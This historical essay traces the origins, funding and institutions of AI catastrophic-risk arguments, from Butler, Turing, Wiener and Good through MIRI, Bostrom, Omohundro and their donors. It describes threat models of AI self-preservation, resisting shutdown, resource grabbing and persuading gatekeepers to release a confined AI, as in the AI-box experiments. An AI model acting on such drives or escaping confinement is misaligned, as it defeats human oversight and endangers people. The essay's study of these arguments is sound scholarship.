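# The origin of AI risk arguments and their later funding, promotion and institutions

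## What is being confused with what?

Arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) hold that machines much more capable than people could escape human control and do enormous damage, up to human extinction. Mathematicians and computer pioneers raised the possibility in the mid-twentieth century. From about 2000 a few small organisations in the United States and Britain turned it into a research subject, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics often say the arguments come from Silicon Valley, because many of the people involved live around San Francisco and several of the best-known donors made their money in technology.

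Saying that AI risk arguments "come from" Silicon Valley can mean that someone there stated them first, funded them, made them famous, or built organisations around them. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, but they are very easy to confuse, even for people who aren't arguing for a side.

### A sentence about 2005

The early history of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is a small example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In late 2026, the MIRI article in the main online encyclopedia covered the early years in three sentences. According to the first, the institute was founded in 2000 to speed up AI. The second states that Yudkowsky then began to worry about the dangers, but gives no date. According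 to the third, in 2005 the institute "began operating in Silicon Valley and focused on" finding and handling such dangers.

Each clause is defensible alone. But the only year given for the work on risk is 2005 and the only place is Silicon Valley, so a reader will probably conclude that the institute moved to California and became concerned about AI risk there.

MIRI's history page gives a different order. It says that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning very capable AI with human values would be a problem, and that the institute moved most of its research onto that problem in the same years. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) dates the shift to around 2003, although the encyclopedia cites it for the 2005 sentence. The encyclopedia's other source, The New Yorker's profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), says only that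 the institute "began to operate out of Silicon Valley" in 2005 and that its founder published a good deal on the dangers of AI. Neither source says that the worry began with the move. The encyclopedia seems to have combined the place and year from the profile with the change of purpose from the update.

MIRI has some reason to favour a history in which it saw the danger early, so documents from the time are better evidence than its own account. McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired report from April, wrote that Yudkowsky, then 21 and living in Atlanta, had just released a very long essay. In McCullagh's summary, a sufficiently smart computer with some means of harming people might decide that it did not need them or want them around. The finished version of the essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out in June. It used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions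 benefit people and do not harm them, and described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity".

The copy of that text now in circulation contains a second error of the same kind. Its suggested citation, which the institute evidently added later, places the publisher in San Francisco in June 2001, but the institute did not move from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area until 2 February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Anyone who relied on the title page would wrongly take it as proof of a Californian origin.

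Yudkowsky noticed the danger from AI well before he changed his plans because of it. In 2001 he was still trying to hasten the Singularity, a point at which progress becomes too fast to predict, and McCullagh quoted an earlier essay in which he put his allegiance to it above his allegiance to humanity. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 without really believing that failure could happen. He concluded that he had to stop only in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done.

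The institute's official purpose changed even more slowly. According to Timelines, the mission on its first tax filings was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and as late as 2009 the institute still listed developing a safe general AI among its aims. This is probably why *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), an academic history of the field, says it is unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to build or speed up advanced AI. The 2001 documents from Atlanta are still enough to establish when the worry about AI began.

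A critic could fairly reply that the ideas may have reached Atlanta by mailing list. Yudkowsky had belonged to an online discussion group of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology, which was run by a Californian organisation called the Extropy Institute. Someone could test this hypothesis by reading the list's old messages, but the 2005 move is not evidence either way.

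### Four stages and the question for each

It helps to give the four meanings names.

| Stage | What happens | Question that identifies it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Someone states an argument for the first time, with its premises and its conclusion | Who first stated it? | Dated papers, talks and letters |
| Funding | Someone gives money to people or organisations to develop or spread an argument | Who paid? | Grant records, tax filings, fundraising appeals |
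| Amplification | Someone makes an existing argument known to more people | Who spread it? | Conference programmes, books, press coverage, online forums |
| Institutionalization | An argument acquires lasting organisations, jobs, training routes and a place where its proponents gather | Where did its people and organisations settle? | Addresses, staff lists, founding documents |

The definition of formulation excludes vague forerunners such as *Frankenstein*, a story about a creation that turns on its maker. Many people had this fear long before anyone made an argument for it. These forerunners have no premises that a reader could check or dispute.

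Even with a definition, it can be unclear where an argument originated. Where an author worked, and with whom, is usually more informative than where the argument was first presented. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) from Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Chilton, Berkshire. He noted that the paper grew partly out of a talk at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962. That doesn't make the argument Californian in the sense the critics intend, because Good was a visiting speaker at a neuropsychiatric institute, not a product of the computer industry several hundred kilometres to the north.

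In these terms, the institute's move in 2005 counts as institutionalization. Yudkowsky mostly came to accept a worry that others had voiced decades earlier, so his change of mind doesn't count as formulation. Even the corrected date therefore doesn't establish who first stated the arguments.

### The four core arguments

"AI risk" covers many things, including biased software and automated weapons. The dispute about origins mostly concerns four arguments.

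The **intelligence explosion** is Good's idea. If engineers built a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual task, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was asking what would happen if this continued without a person running each round. The argument does not establish how large each improvement would be. The New Yorker reported that AI researchers who discussed it at a meeting in Asilomar, California, wondered whether there was an upper limit, and whether better software alone could replace the slow process of learning from experience.

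**Orthogonality** concerns the relation between intelligence and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A skilled locksmith, for example, can fit locks for householders or open them for burglars. The claim is about what is possible. It doesn't give a probability that intelligent machines will have bad goals, and only removes one reason for assuming they will have good ones. The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) began with that assumption. By MIRI's own account, its founders wanted AI quickly because they thought greater intelligence brought greater morality.

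**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world both need money and good health. Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping their final goals from being changed. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without hating people, it would have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and stop anyone from interfering, because both would lead to more paperclips.

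The last argument is the **difficulty of specifying human values**. People giving orders leave most of what they want unsaid and count on the listener to fill it in. Bostrom compares the problem to fairy tales about genies, in which a carelessly worded wish turns into a curse. Burden and colleagues give the example of a system ordered to solve world hunger that kills people when they become hungry. They also show why patching the order is harder than it looks. If the paperclip machine must make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

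Yudkowsky had already discussed a case like this in 2001, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, converts the whole solar system into computing hardware. He was fairly relaxed about it at the time. He pointed out that everyone who hears the story can tell the outcome is unfriendly, because human minds contain the complicated machinery for making such judgements, and that an AI that fully understood that machinery might avoid the mistake. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it would be to build such an AI.

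The catastrophic conclusion depends on several of these arguments together. A badly specified goal is only a nuisance in a thermostat, and an intelligence explosion might be very good if the machine had the right goals. The arguments also have different authors and dates, so tracing the intelligence explosion to Good in 1965 does not explain where orthogonality came from.

### Why the stages run together

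Part of the confusion is innocent, because the same people did several of these jobs. Bostrom wrote the 2012 paper, but he had also founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and The New Yorker reported that he spent time on conferences and fundraising. Before that, he had co-founded an association of transhumanists and explained its ideas to the BBC. A single book can also belong to two stages. According to Burden and colleagues, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the existing ideas along with many others, which is partly new formulation. Media coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk then brought the book a much wider audience, which is amplification.

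The dates are also close together. According to Timelines, between February 2005 and May 2006 the Singularity Institute moved to the Bay Area, Yudkowsky wrote chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes, the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations, and the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference about the future of AI, at Stanford University. A one-line summary of the period will almost inevitably blend the writing with the funding, publicity and relocation.

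Thiel's matching offer opened in December 2005, so it cannot explain a treatise that Yudkowsky had finished four and a half years earlier. It could well help explain what came later, such as who could afford to keep working and which lines of thought got written up. To establish that, a critic would need evidence connecting the money to the text, such as a research programme that changed direction after a grant. Dealings between a donor and an author are a reason to look for such evidence. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a different claim when they criticise a culture shared by seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. That claim needs its own kind of support.

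Defenders of the arguments make the reverse mistake when they use the arguments' origin to answer criticism of their later funding. Good was working in Berkshire when he described the intelligence explosion, so Silicon Valley engineers didn't invent the idea. But that doesn't answer the claim that technology funders later decided which arguments reached the public, or which young researchers could make a living from them.

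## When and where was each core argument first stated?

Good described the intelligence explosion six years before his 1965 paper, and some of the worries behind the other core arguments are even older.

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, posted a useful chronology of the early texts in March 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had started. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists what he considered the significant new ideas up to 1993. He found that they had grown gradually, "as they passed from mind to mind over the course of many decades".

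Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, warned in 1863 that people were building their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on automata that build other automata. He thought that above some critical size each generation could be more complex than the last, and that the process could become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually to take control. By 1959 I. J. Good had set out the whole intelligence explosion argument. He added that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute,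 instead credits Good with proposing the idea in 1965.

Muehlhauser was looking for earlier versions of ideas he already held, and this affected how he described what he found. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots ordered to keep people from harm end up lobotomising anyone who resists. Muehlhauser filed it under the "fragility & complexity of human values", a phrase in the vocabulary the institute used some sixty years later. One reader commented that he had cherry-picked believers and ignored qualified sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked for criticism from before 1993, the reader answered that nobody bothers to refute an idea until it becomes popular. This is a reasonable point about how little the ideas had been tested, though it doesn't change who had them.

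The list also omits Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, although he published a clear version of the worry about controlling machines in 1960. Omissions like this strengthen the case that the arguments developed gradually, because each adds another author.

### Forerunners and full statements

Who counts as first depends on how much of an argument a text has to contain. Butler's premise was that machines were improving every day, and he concluded that they would eventually hold supremacy. He didn't explain why a superior machine would act against people. Turing had a better premise because he described how machines might learn, but the passage Muehlhauser quotes doesn't explain what goals they would have. Turing has a good claim to be first if the argument only has to explain how people could lose control, but both men are forerunners if it also has to explain why machines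 would act against people.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*, Wiener considered machines that work too fast for people to intervene once they have started them. He argued that people who use such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. This argument has premises and a conclusion, so it counts as a formulation of the difficulty of specifying human values. If fiction also counts, Williamson came before Wiener, and the first genie story came earlier still.

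Instrumental convergence is harder to date. On the page *Basic AI drives*, LessWrong Wiki editors credited Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto who set out his version in 2007, with first exploring the idea. Muehlhauser found it thirty years earlier in a novel, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about an intelligent program that comes to seek survival and resources. He also quoted a 1970 paper in which Good explained why people might not be able to switch off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good didn't explain why machines with quite different goals would all have reason to prevent a shutdown.

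In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in a part of *Creating Friendly AI* headed "Convergent Subgoals" that some subgoals would arise under many different top-level goals even if nobody designed them in. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if a capable agent with the same goal exists in the future, and surviving is a simple way to ensure that. He thought the same pressure would favour turning all the matter in the solar system into computers. He also gave exceptions, such as a machine whose task can never be undone, which has no reason to survive after finishing it.

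Yudkowsky had therefore made a general claim, with a reason and limits, six years before Omohundro's talk. He was as relaxed about it as he was about the machine that solves the Riemann hypothesis, and called convergent subgoals "not a killer problem" because a subgoal has no power to override the goal it serves. But he also gave the pull towards converting all available matter as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was friendly. Omohundro's version is more alarming and better supported, which could be a reason to prefer it, but the wiki is wrong about who explored the idea first.

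Orthogonality has a shorter history. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. He asserted that such a goal was possible more than he argued for it, but he did argue that the superintelligence would resist, because an agent that wants X can see that coming to want Y would make X less likely. The paper still ended by recommending that superintelligence be built "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help prevent other disasters. Bostrom named orthogonality and defended it properly in a 2012 paper, two years before *Superintelligence*.

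The table gives the main candidates, including the forerunners and the later restatements.

| Argument | Author and year | Place of work | Who paid the author | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will supersede people | Samuel Butler, 1863 | Canterbury, New Zealand | Himself, as a sheep farmer | Letter to *The Press*, Christchurch |
| Learning machines could take control | Alan Turing, 1951 | University of Manchester | The university | Talk to a Manchester discussion society |
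| Difficulty of specifying values | Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | MIT | *Science* |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, 1965 (earlier version 1959) | Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, Chilton | Presumably those employers | *Advances in Computers*, an academic series |
| Superintelligence would escape confinement | Vernor Vinge, 1993 | San Diego State University | The university | Symposium with NASA sponsorship |
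| Instrumental convergence | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Singularity Institute, Atlanta | The institute, with money from the Atkinses | Online treatise |
| Arbitrary goals and goal preservation | Bostrom, 2003 | Philosophy Faculty, Oxford | No funder named | Conference volume |
| Instrumental convergence, derived from economics | Steve Omohundro, 2007 | Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto | His own company | Singularity Summit, San Francisco |
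| The same, with additions | Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto | His own company | Conference at the University of Memphis |
| Fragility of human values | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2009 | Singularity Institute, Bay Area | Very probably the institute | Blog essay |
| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence as named theses | Nick Bostrom, 2012 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | The university's institute | *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal |

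The payment column mostly lists employers, and a salary is weak evidence that the employer influenced a particular argument. Turing, Wiener and Vinge had ordinary academic jobs, and nothing suggests that anyone hired them to write about dangerous machines.

Unlike the other payers, the Singularity Institute existed to work on advanced AI. Yudkowsky signed his announcement of the 2001 draft as its research fellow. The nearest evidence for 2009 is a set of interview notes from February 2011 by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), which include him among the institute's salaried full-time employees.

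### Before and after 2005

The institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, and Thiel made his first matching offer that December. Seven of the eleven statements came before both events and four came after both, so their dates can't separate any effect of the move from any effect of Thiel's money.

The intelligence explosion and the control worry were stated decades before either event, so neither event can have produced them. Instrumental convergence was stated about four years before the events if Yudkowsky's 2001 text counts, and more than a year after them if the history starts with Omohundro. Bostrom asserted orthogonality in 2003, before both events, and defended it in full in 2012, after both, but he was working in Oxford both times. He wasn't the only person there working on it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, another paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, argues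 that high intelligence is no reason to presume that an artificial agent will be moral.

People also refined the arguments a good deal in the years just before the move, including the claim that people couldn't keep a superintelligence safely locked up. In 1993, Vinge had asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given enough time, he wrote, such a prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

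Yudkowsky turned this into an experiment in March 2002. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out, and according to Timelines the gatekeeper released it. A second gatekeeper did the same that July. Bostrom cited the experiment in 2003 as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence with only a text link to the world might persuade someone to let it out. Two volunteers are very little evidence, and neither was dealing with a superintelligence. The thought experiment, both trials and Bostrom's citation all came before the institute moved to California.

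Outsiders were also criticizing the institute by May 2003, when Bill Hibbard published *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on a University of Wisconsin website. His first objection was that the guidelines ignored politics (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress produced would be unworkable and had relied on developers' own incentives, but Hibbard thought safe AI would need a political process.

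In May 2004, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* revised his account of what a friendly machine should aim at. The citation in the reissued text includes San Francisco, the same mistake as in the reissue of *Creating Friendly AI*.

After the move, the Californian addresses are accurate. A draft of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is dated 31 August 2006 and gives an address in Palo Alto. His 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", came out of the same setting and went considerably further than Wiener, who had warned about giving a machine the wrong purpose. Yudkowsky argued that even a nearly right purpose could ruin the future, for instance if it included everything people value except their dislike of boredom.

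The institute's new location or new donor could have influenced these later texts. Their dates don't prove that, and the 2009 essay continues a line of thought that Yudkowsky had begun in Atlanta.

### The Californian cases

The before-and-after test only shows whether an argument came from the institute's Silicon Valley period. The history has other connections to California, and some of them make it harder to claim that the arguments originated entirely elsewhere.

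Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) did more than any other text to spread the word "Singularity", which the institute took for its name. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University, far from Silicon Valley, and wrote science fiction. According to the essay, he first presented it at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first attempt at the idea in print.

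*Whole Earth Review*, a Bay Area magazine, then printed a slightly changed version of Vinge's essay in its Winter 1993 issue, according to the note on Vinge (1993) in *Technological Singularity*. Of the four stages, this is amplification, since the essay already existed.

The Extropians mailing list, the Extropy Institute's discussion group, is a harder case. It started in 1991, and its organisers were mainly around Los Angeles. Yudkowsky and his future backer, the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, met there after both had been on the list for several years. Muehlhauser said that people proposed important new ideas in hundreds of discussions on the list, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed these ideas in public.

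The documents support him. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the draft of his treatise to the list on 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The draft's table of contents already included "Convergent subgoals". He said he was circulating it "in the community first" for comments, before the official launch. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology organisation, also announced the draft on its news site and called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate. Its chairman, K. Eric Drexler, supplied a quotation praising the finished version. Two years later, Bostrom's Oxford paper cited both the treatise and a discussion of Vinge's ideas in *Extropy Online*.

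So the first known readers of one core argument belonged to a community with Californian organisers, and another core argument reached print in a paper by someone who read that community's work. These links matter more than the move in 2005 because a critic can point to them as a plausible way for a particular culture to have shaped the arguments while people were still writing them.

The list doesn't tie the arguments to a place, because subscribers could write from anywhere, and Yudkowsky was living in Atlanta when he posted the announcement. It is better evidence for a link to transhumanism than for a link to Silicon Valley. It doesn't help with Wiener or Good, who had published decades before it existed.

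Researchers can only partly check how much the list contributed. Muehlhauser thought that subscribers had agreed to keep everything from before 1998 private, and he collected the later messages. When another LessWrong user put the collection online, it contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Messages from the first few years may still be unavailable. An argument could have appeared on the list before anyone published it, but neither side can use that as evidence until someone finds the message.

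Omohundro's is the clearest example of a core argument taking shape in Silicon Valley. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007) mentioned that he ran a company there and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. On 9 September 2007 he spoke at the institute's second Summit in San Francisco. The organisers were open about the event's promotional purpose. The institute's director, Emerson (2007), wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that the low ticket price was meant to bring in a large audience and raise awareness.

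Yudkowsky had simply assumed a machine that pursues goals efficiently. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, tried to show why very different machines would end up that way. He started from the theory of rational choice that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In this theory, a rational agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

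Economists had derived this rule from axioms, but Omohundro saw that a machine with a messy design might not obey the axioms. He therefore asked how breaking the rule would harm such a machine. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without getting anything they want. Omohundro called such weaknesses vulnerabilities. Evolution removes only those that animals encounter, but a machine that can redesign itself has a reason to find and remove all of them in advance.

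That would make self-improving machines more like the rational agents described in textbooks, whatever their original design. Such a machine needs space, time, matter and usable energy for almost any goal. Omohundro derived four "drives" from this: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of reaching its goals. He acknowledged that a machine could go against a drive if its goals explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

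Omohundro's argument has gaps. A machine might leave some vulnerabilities in place because removing them would take too many resources, and Omohundro assumed that the machine could redesign itself well enough to look for them. But the argument has explicit premises and a conclusion, and the premises go beyond what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, so it counts as a new formulation of instrumental convergence.

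The Summit also seems to have been its first public presentation. Omohundro told the audience that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix, so he hadn't developed it for the talk. But he only posted the paper on his website on 5 October, introducing it as the analysis from the Summit (Omohundro 2007, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*). His Stanford lecture followed on 24 October (Omohundro 2007, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*), and his better-known paper "The Basic AI Drives" at the end of November. He may have presented the argument at a private seminar before September. On the dates available, an important version of one of the arguments was first made public at an event for publicising AI risk.

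People around the institute also influenced the content of Omohundro's paper. When he spoke in Memphis in March 2008, he said that comments, particularly from Carl Shulman, had prompted several additions. Shulman had been the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third confinement experiment, in August 2005, and later became a visiting fellow at the institute. One of his contributions was an exception to the rule that machines will protect their goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that a machine in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and let its rivals see the change so that they would be afraid to attack.

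## Who paid for the work, and when did technology money arrive?

Omohundro's own company supported him while he wrote. The people at the Singularity Institute needed donors. The first donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins in Georgia, already had money from technology.

The Atkinses, though, were funding an institute whose first aim, by MIRI's own account, was to speed up AI, not to work on catastrophic risk. It kept paying Yudkowsky after he changed his mind and began to warn about AI. Anyone who thinks that donors paid for his conclusion has to explain why he reached it at an institute first funded to speed up AI.

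It is hard to tell how much they gave. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists only donors who gave $5,000 or more and want to be acknowledged, and the Atkinses aren't on it. A LessWrong user went through the institute's tax filings while deciding whether to donate, and posted the results as *SIAI* (2011), after the institute's initials at the time. From 2002 to 2005, Yudkowsky received grants for AI research instead of a salary. According to the filings, none of the grant money came from the public, because he was also an officer of the institute. That suggests the money came from a few insiders, most likely the Atkinses.

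An earlier draft of the same analysis, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), gives the official purpose of the grants as work relevant to the Singularity, AI or Friendly AI. This was broad enough to cover both building AI and working on its risks. The sums were small, and at the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000 in the bank.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the payroll

Thiel's offer to match $100,000 was therefore large by the institute's standards. The drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and reached the matching limit, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors six days before it ended, according to Timelines. In 2006 the institute began paying its officers salaries, and its spending on them rose sharply.

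In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, or 39% of the $323,000 given by the three largest individual donors. The best figures for later years are in GiveWell's notes from a February 2011 interview with the institute's staff, who estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, or between 36% and 50%. The chief operating officer later emailed that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010, so Thiel's share was probably below 40%. He would still have been very hard to replace. *SIAI Fundraising* says that the institute could not have done what it did without his early support, and urges readers to find other donors.

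In early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, mostly on people. Four full-time salaries took $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky, and a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month in housing, food and stipends. By then the Singularity Summits, which Thiel had helped to start, roughly covered their own costs.

All four core arguments existed in some form before Thiel's first gift, but his money may have helped pay for a later version of one of them, "Value is Fragile". The essay belongs to Yudkowsky's long LessWrong series, and the institute listed the completion of that series among the year's achievements in its 2009 tax filing. Yudkowsky was drawing his ordinary salary at the time, and Thiel was one of the main people keeping the institute solvent. This is about the closest connection in the records between Bay Area money and the text of a core argument.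 The records contain no sign that Thiel asked for the essay or influenced its content.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded the internet telephone company Skype, became involved five years after Thiel. Between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011, he and Edwin Evans, another entrepreneur, offered to match donations up to $125,000. The institute's staff told GiveWell that Tallinn had first spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and hadn't found one.

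If that account is right, the arguments attracted the donor, who had no part in creating them. But the staff gave the account while trying to impress GiveWell, and a few days in one region is a rather short search for objections. The account also makes the geography less simple, because the donor was Estonian but made up his mind partly through conversations in California.

By April 2026 MIRI had credited Tallinn with a total of $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since MIRI's totals for recent donors include matching funds that their gifts attracted. Some later donors gave far more, including Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and gave $5.4 million.

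### Oxford, Cambridge and Boston

The Future of Humanity Institute began at Oxford in 2005 as part of a school that James Martin had paid for. Martin was a British author and computing consultant who lived in Bermuda. His fortune came from computing but had no particular connection with Silicon Valley. Bostrom was running the institute when he named and defended orthogonality in one of the most important papers in the field. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by a Facebook fortune, later became a major supporter of the institute, which Oxford closed in 2024.

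Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* notes that he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which started in the Boston area. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, about six times what the Thiel Foundation gave MIRI in total. The institute chose 37 teams in the first round of an open competition for research grants. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the summer before, so the gift paid researchers to work on arguments that were already in print.

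The table sets out what each of these donors paid for, and how far the core arguments had got when the money arrived.

| Donor and period | Fortune and base | Recipient and known sum | Main use | State of the core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins, from 2000 | Internet business, Georgia | Singularity Institute, sum unclear | Yudkowsky's research | Intelligence explosion and difficulty of specifying values already stated; Yudkowsky stated instrumental convergence in 2001 |
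| James Martin, from 2005 | Computing books and consultancy, Bermuda | Oxford school housing the Future of Humanity Institute | Research posts | Orthogonality asserted but not yet defended in full |
| Peter Thiel, 2005–2015 | PayPal and investments, Bay Area | Singularity Institute, $1.6 million | Salaries, fellows and events | All four stated at least in outline; fuller versions followed |
| Jaan Tallinn, from 2010 | Skype, Estonia | Singularity Institute, $1.6 million | Salaries and fellows | All but the full defence of orthogonality |
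| Elon Musk, 2015 | PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, Los Angeles | Future of Life Institute, $10 million | Research grants | All four published in full |
| Open Philanthropy, from 2016 | Facebook, Bay Area | MIRI, $15.9 million | Salaries | All four published in full |

Every donor in the table made money from computing or the internet, so critics who describe the funding as technology money are right. That description also fits MIRI's other large donors, who include several cryptocurrency investors and the main developer of a widely used piece of video software. The narrower description "Bay Area money" fits only Thiel and Open Philanthropy, not the two people who paid for the institute's first five years.

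Critics sometimes use the two descriptions interchangeably because they suspect that people who got rich from technology share an outlook wherever they live. That may be true, but then Silicon Valley is irrelevant, because the suspicion is about a profession or a class.

### A funder that first said no

GiveWell looks for charities where donations do an unusual amount of good, and its supporters kept asking it about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky, the staff member responsible, said he was open to changing his mind in either direction and planned to attend that year's Summit.

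By the interview of February 2011, Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival and that a friendly one would be enormously valuable if it came first. But he doubted that this team could do anything about it. They had few publications outside philosophy, no patents and no commercial products, and the experts he thought best placed to judge their ideas mostly ignored them. The staff answered that publishing advances in general AI could be dangerous. They weren't yet asking GiveWell for a recommendation.

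In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still wouldn't recommend the institute. He criticised the institute's reasoning as well as its management.

One of Karnofsky's objections was to the plan to build a machine with a carefully designed friendly goal. Even if the institute had a formal argument that the goal was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this one could be tried only once. The formal definition of safety could be wrong, or the machine could have a flawed picture of the world that only became apparent after it had changed a great deal.

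He also thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky expected that very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which would be much safer and could even help people study how to give an AI friendly goals. He complained that the institute's supporters kept referring him to Omohundro's 2008 paper, which assumed that an AI would have goals and act on them. The complaint was fair to the extent that Omohundro's argument for these drives applies only to a system that pursues goals.

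Karnofsky considered the reply that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of friendliness, so the sensible response would be to prevent them from launching such systems. That answer has held up, but his expectation about tools hasn't, because developers have since built many agents. In September 2026 the successor to the grantmaker he later led cited the rise of AI agents that write software as one reason for urgency.

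He thought withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

Karnofsky judged the cause separately from the institute. In the same post, he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and promised to look into it further. By then, GiveWell had begun working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, with Karnofsky as executive director.

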